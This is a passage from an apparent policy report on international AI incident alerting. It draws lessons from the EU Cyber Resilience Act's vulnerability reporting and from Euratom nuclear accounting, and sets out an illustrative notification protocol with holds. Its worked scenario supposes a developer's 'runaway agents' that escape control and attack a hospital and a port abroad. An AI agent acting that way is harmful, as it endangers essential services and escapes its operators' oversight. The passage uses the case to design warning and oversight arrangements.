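The stricter exception applies only to the 72-hour notification of an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer has to invoke it by indicating that attackers are known to have used the flaw only in the receiving team's country, that spreading the information would harm that country's essential interests, or that further sharing would create an imminent high cybersecurity risk. ENISA then learns that a notification exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that somebody raised security grounds. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the EU's market, it must recommend that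 the national team release the rest, but it can't order the team to do so.

It's odd to ask a company to judge the essential interests of a state. In practice, an official would probably have to suggest that the manufacturer claim the exception. Still, the exception doesn't apply to the early warning or to any report of a severe incident, so no government can stop ENISA from learning within a day that something is wrong, as long as the manufacturer obeys the law.

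Under Article 17, ENISA can also send notified information to EU-CyCLONe, a network of national officials who manage large cyber crises. The regulation doesn't specify whether ENISA may do this while a national team is holding the same notification. An AI treaty would need a rule for this case before the first emergency.

### How national teams gained control of the delay

The European Commission's original proposal, from September 2022, was much closer to direct reporting. Manufacturers would have had to notify only ENISA, an EU agency, within 24 hours. ENISA would then have forwarded the report to the national teams concerned, but could have delayed doing so on cybersecurity grounds.

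The member states didn't accept this. In July 2023 the Council, which represents their governments, agreed on a version that sent reports to the national teams and left ENISA to run the platform. Under the EU treaties, national security remains each member state's own responsibility, and a government may want to defend against a live flaw in popular software, or to use it. There was also a practical argument, since the national teams already handled incidents with local companies and ENISA was a small agency with little experience of doing so. The European Parliament wanted to keep ENISA as the recipient, which would have given manufacturers a single place to report and the EU an early view of cross-border attacks.

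In October 2023, more than 50 cybersecurity experts objected to the reporting duty itself in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of software with unfixed flaws, which hackers might steal and intelligence services might use for spying. They asked for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack, and wanted manufacturers to report flaws only once a fix was available.

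At the end of November 2023, the negotiators agreed that reports would go to the national teams and ENISA at the same time, with a narrow exception to ENISA's access. The national teams got the power to delay sharing reports. The Parliament approved the result on 12 March 2024 in a resolution titled *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

The experts got only part of what they wanted. A recital reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) exempts flaws that researchers find in good faith, and Article 16 requires unfixed flaws to be handled on a need-to-know basis. But the 24-hour deadline remained, and the reporting articles don't forbid governments from exploiting what they learn. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), still describes the collected reports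 as an extraordinary target.

The worry is reasonable, though the early warning gives a thief less than the letter implied. It has to identify where the product is sold, but it doesn't have to include how the attack works. Criminals would still be interested in a list of products under attack, but they couldn't break into anything with the list alone. An AI alerting body would have the same reason to collect as little technical detail as possible in the first hours.

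The history also shows how reluctant governments are to let anyone else control the delay. Even EU members, which share a court and a legislature, wouldn't leave the decision to their own agency. The United States and China would presumably want at least as much control.

### The first three months

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duties began and published the web address only the day before, so manufacturers had little chance to practise.

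Some early evidence suggests that the system functions. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported on 1 December that the German government's first assessment found the reporting processes running, but with problems in testing bodies and capacity. No public figures are known on how many notifications manufacturers have filed, how many arrived on time or how often a national team has delayed one. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. The Act shows that governments can agree on parallel notification and build it, but there is hardly any evidence yet on whether it speeds up warnings.

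The small print is more informative. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, noted that companies must type each notification into a web form, because the first version can't take reports directly from their own software. ENISA's guidance, updated in mid-October, lists several other weak points:

- If a manufacturer picks the wrong country, the national team may invalidate the notification, and the manufacturer has to file again.
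- A representative whose link to the manufacturer nobody has yet verified can submit up to 20 notifications.
- If the platform is down, the manufacturer should wait until it works again. It may contact its national team directly in the meantime, but still has to file the form later.
- The platform's counter for the 72-hour notification runs from the early warning and not from the moment of discovery, so it can show a report as overdue too soon.
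- Voluntary reports aren't possible on the platform yet. Outsiders have to contact a national team.

An AI alerting body should forward misdirected alerts rather than cancel them, and it would need a telephone line in case its website fails. Accepting reports before verifying the sender is the right choice in an emergency, provided that staff call the sender back before they warn anyone. The lack of a voluntary channel would matter more for AI, because outside researchers found some of the worst incidents of 2026.

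### Nuclear accounts in the European Union

Nuclear operators in the EU have reported directly to the European Commission for decades. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the Commission checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, and it collects records of that material from the operators of reactors, fuel plants and storage sites. The current rules are in Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974, which replaced a 2005 regulation.

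An operator keeps a record of the material it receives, uses and ships. It reports changes every month and takes a physical inventory about once a year. Inspectors from the Commission visit the site and compare the accounts with the material.

The Commission then sends accounting data to the International Atomic Energy Agency. For EU countries without nuclear weapons, it does this under a 1973 agreement between those countries, Euratom and the agency. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement. The information passes from a company to a regional institution and then to a global one, and no ministry has to approve each report.

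This is good evidence that governments can accept direct reporting by companies, even about nuclear material, but it is weak evidence about emergency alerts. The accounts follow a schedule and a standard format, so the government knows in advance what the operator will send. Figures that arrive two weeks after the end of the month are still useful, but an alert about agents in a hospital would be useless if it came two weeks late. Inspectors can also weigh a container of uranium to check the accounts, but they have no comparable way to count escaped agents.

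One Euratom duty is closer to an alert. If an unusual event leads an operator to think it may have lost nuclear material, the operator must send the Commission a special report without waiting for the monthly accounts.

In a radiation emergency, though, the EU relies on governments to report. A 1987 Council decision requires any government that takes widespread measures to protect its population from radiation to notify the Commission and the member states that may be affected. The same companies that report directly on their stocks of nuclear material go through their governments in a reactor emergency. This is probably largely because emergencies involve evacuations and public warnings, which governments control. Officials would make the same argument about AI emergencies.

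Routine reporting could still help an AI alerting body keep its list of companies' duty officers up to date.

### Four mixed designs

The table compares four ways an AI treaty could combine the government's role and the company's. A hostile government here means one that wants to stop the warning.

| Design | Slow government | Silent government | Hostile government | Company is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
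| Parallel notification | The alerting body goes ahead after its own check | The body goes ahead without an official account | Has to stop the company from sending | The body's check is the only filter |
| Parallel notification with a hold | Delay ends when the hold expires | No delay, if officials have to request the hold | Uses the full hold every time | Officials have time to object |
| Home-state routing, with direct reporting after a deadline | Other countries may wait for the whole deadline | Other countries wait, and then the company must act | Sends an empty answer to stop the clock, or threatens the company | Officials can correct the alert before it goes abroad |
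| Advance state consent for named companies | No delay for companies on the list | No list, so no protected direct reports | Lists nobody, or removes a company | Government can remove a careless company |

Plain *parallel notification* is the fastest of these options when the company is honest and competent. The home government can start responding at once, and other countries don't have to wait for it. Its weakness is that mistaken alerts also spread quickly. If the company wrongly blames country A's government and the alerting body believes it, the warning may reach country C before A's officials have read their copy.

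A *hold* deals with this by giving officials a few hours to object. Officials should have to request the hold and give a reason, because if it began automatically, a ministry with nobody on duty would delay every warning by the full period. The Cyber Resilience Act rightly requires a national team to decide to withhold a notification and justify the decision. A hostile government will still find a reason each time, so the hold needs a fixed limit and no renewals.

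*Home-state routing with a deadline* would let the company report directly if its government hadn't forwarded the alert within, say, 24 hours. Security researchers use a similar deadline with software companies. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline works because the researchers want to publish. An AI developer might be relieved to hear nothing from its government and let the deadline pass without reporting, so the treaty would have to require the direct report.

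Another problem with the deadline is that nobody abroad knows it is running. If the developer and its government agree to keep quiet, the alerting body won't know there is a report to ask about. Simultaneous notice avoids this, even with a long hold. Of the four designs, home-state routing with a deadline also gives officials the most time to pressure the company before anyone else knows.

A deadline may nonetheless be the most that some governments would accept. It is much better than giving a government unlimited discretion, and it would not burden an efficient government.

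*Advance consent* settles whether a company may report to the international body, but not when. A government could put its largest developers and cloud providers on an approved list, as states can authorise companies in advance to apply to the ITU, and still keep the right to hold each alert. The list would give those companies legal certainty in an emergency. But it would probably consist of companies the government already trusts, and a start-up with a dangerous model might not be added until after its first incident.

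Advance consent and a limited hold therefore work best together, because the government approves the channel once and can still protect a secret in a particular alert. No version of joint notification helps if the government forbids its companies to use the channel. The alert would then have to come from the hospital, the cloud provider or an outside researcher.

### An illustration of parallel notification with a hold

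*No government or organisation has adopted this illustrative protocol, and all its times and powers are invented.* It assumes that country A has joined the treaty that created the alerting body and has changed its law to protect companies that use that body.

The developer's engineers discover the runaway agents at 10 p.m. on Saturday, and the company needs 12 hours to agree on an alert, as in the earlier timing example. An early warning of the kind that the Cyber Resilience Act requires would be too thin for the hospital in country B, because it needn't explain how to recognise the attack. The first alert would have to contain at least:

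- the sender's name and a duty officer's telephone number
- when the engineers noticed the agents, and when the activity seems to have begun
- the known and suspected targets, and the countries they are in
- how to recognise the agents' traffic
- whether the agents are still running, and who can switch off the machines
- what the company doesn't know yet
- any details that need special protection, in a separate annex

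The company writes "unknown" for any detail it doesn't yet know, and leaves the root cause, the cost of the damage and who was to blame for its later report.

It goes to A's national contact point and the alerting body in the same message. The developer also calls the hospital, the port operator in country C and the cloud provider in country D. It could make these calls on Saturday night, before the alert is ready, because the hold restricts only the alerting body. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers to inform affected users themselves, even when national teams delay sharing information with each other. The alert is still needed to reach victims the developer hasn't found.

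| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 10 a.m. | The developer sends the alert |
| 10.30 a.m. | The alerting body calls the duty officer back, acknowledges the alert and asks the cloud provider to keep its logs |
| 1 p.m. | Country A requests a hold on the annex, which describes an unpatched flaw in the hospital's software |
| 4 p.m. | The body finishes its check and sends everything except the annex to its member states' contact points |
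| Monday, 10 a.m. | The hold on the annex expires |

Other developers get the traffic pattern at 4 p.m. as well, without the name of the company responsible.

A must request a hold before the body finishes its check. The hold must end within 24 hours of the alert's arrival, and A can't renew it. A can request one only if the details would help other attackers, if release would disrupt an operation to stop the agents, or if A has specific evidence that the alert is wrong. Embarrassment and damage to a company's share price don't count. A has to identify the passages it objects to, and the body sends the rest.

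The flaw needs a special rule, because sending its details to every member state before a fix exists could make matters worse. The developer gives the details to the software's maker on Sunday. If the maker expects a fix by Wednesday morning, 72 hours after the alert, the alerting body may withhold the annex until then. This borrows the Act's 72-hour rule but lets the alerting body decide, rather than A. After Wednesday, the annex goes only to states that show they need it to protect their systems.

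The body's duty director can end a hold early if lives or essential services are in immediate danger and a source independent of the developer has confirmed the attack. The director first gives A one hour to respond. A can complain to a review panel afterwards, but can't suspend the warning during the review. The hold also doesn't apply to a state that has already reported the same attack. If B's contact point reports the break-in on Sunday afternoon, it gets whatever it needs to protect the hospital.

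The override is probably the part governments would be least willing to accept. EU governments allowed ENISA only to recommend release, although states did accept that WHO may share information about a dangerous outbreak without the affected state's cooperation. If governments removed the override, the fixed limit would matter more, because it would still end any hold by Monday morning. Waiting that long would be bad for a hospital under attack but much better than an indefinite hold.

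The same Sunday could go differently. If A's contact point doesn't answer, the warning still goes out at 4 p.m., and the annex is delayed only if the body itself considers it dangerous. If A claims the whole alert is secret, other states hear nothing from the body until Monday at 10 a.m., unless the director overrides the hold. If A's officials persuade the developer on Saturday night to send nothing, the protocol never begins. The body would then depend on the hospital or the cloud provider to raise the alarm, and neither could explain what the agents were.

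The developer could also be wrong. Suppose it finds on Sunday evening that its agents never reached the port in country C, and that the suspicious entries in its logs came from a simulated copy. The body sends a correction to everyone who received the warning. The port operator may have needlessly cut its connections and held up ships for several hours, and somebody would have to decide who pays. Under the protocol, country A wouldn't punish the developer for an honest mistake.
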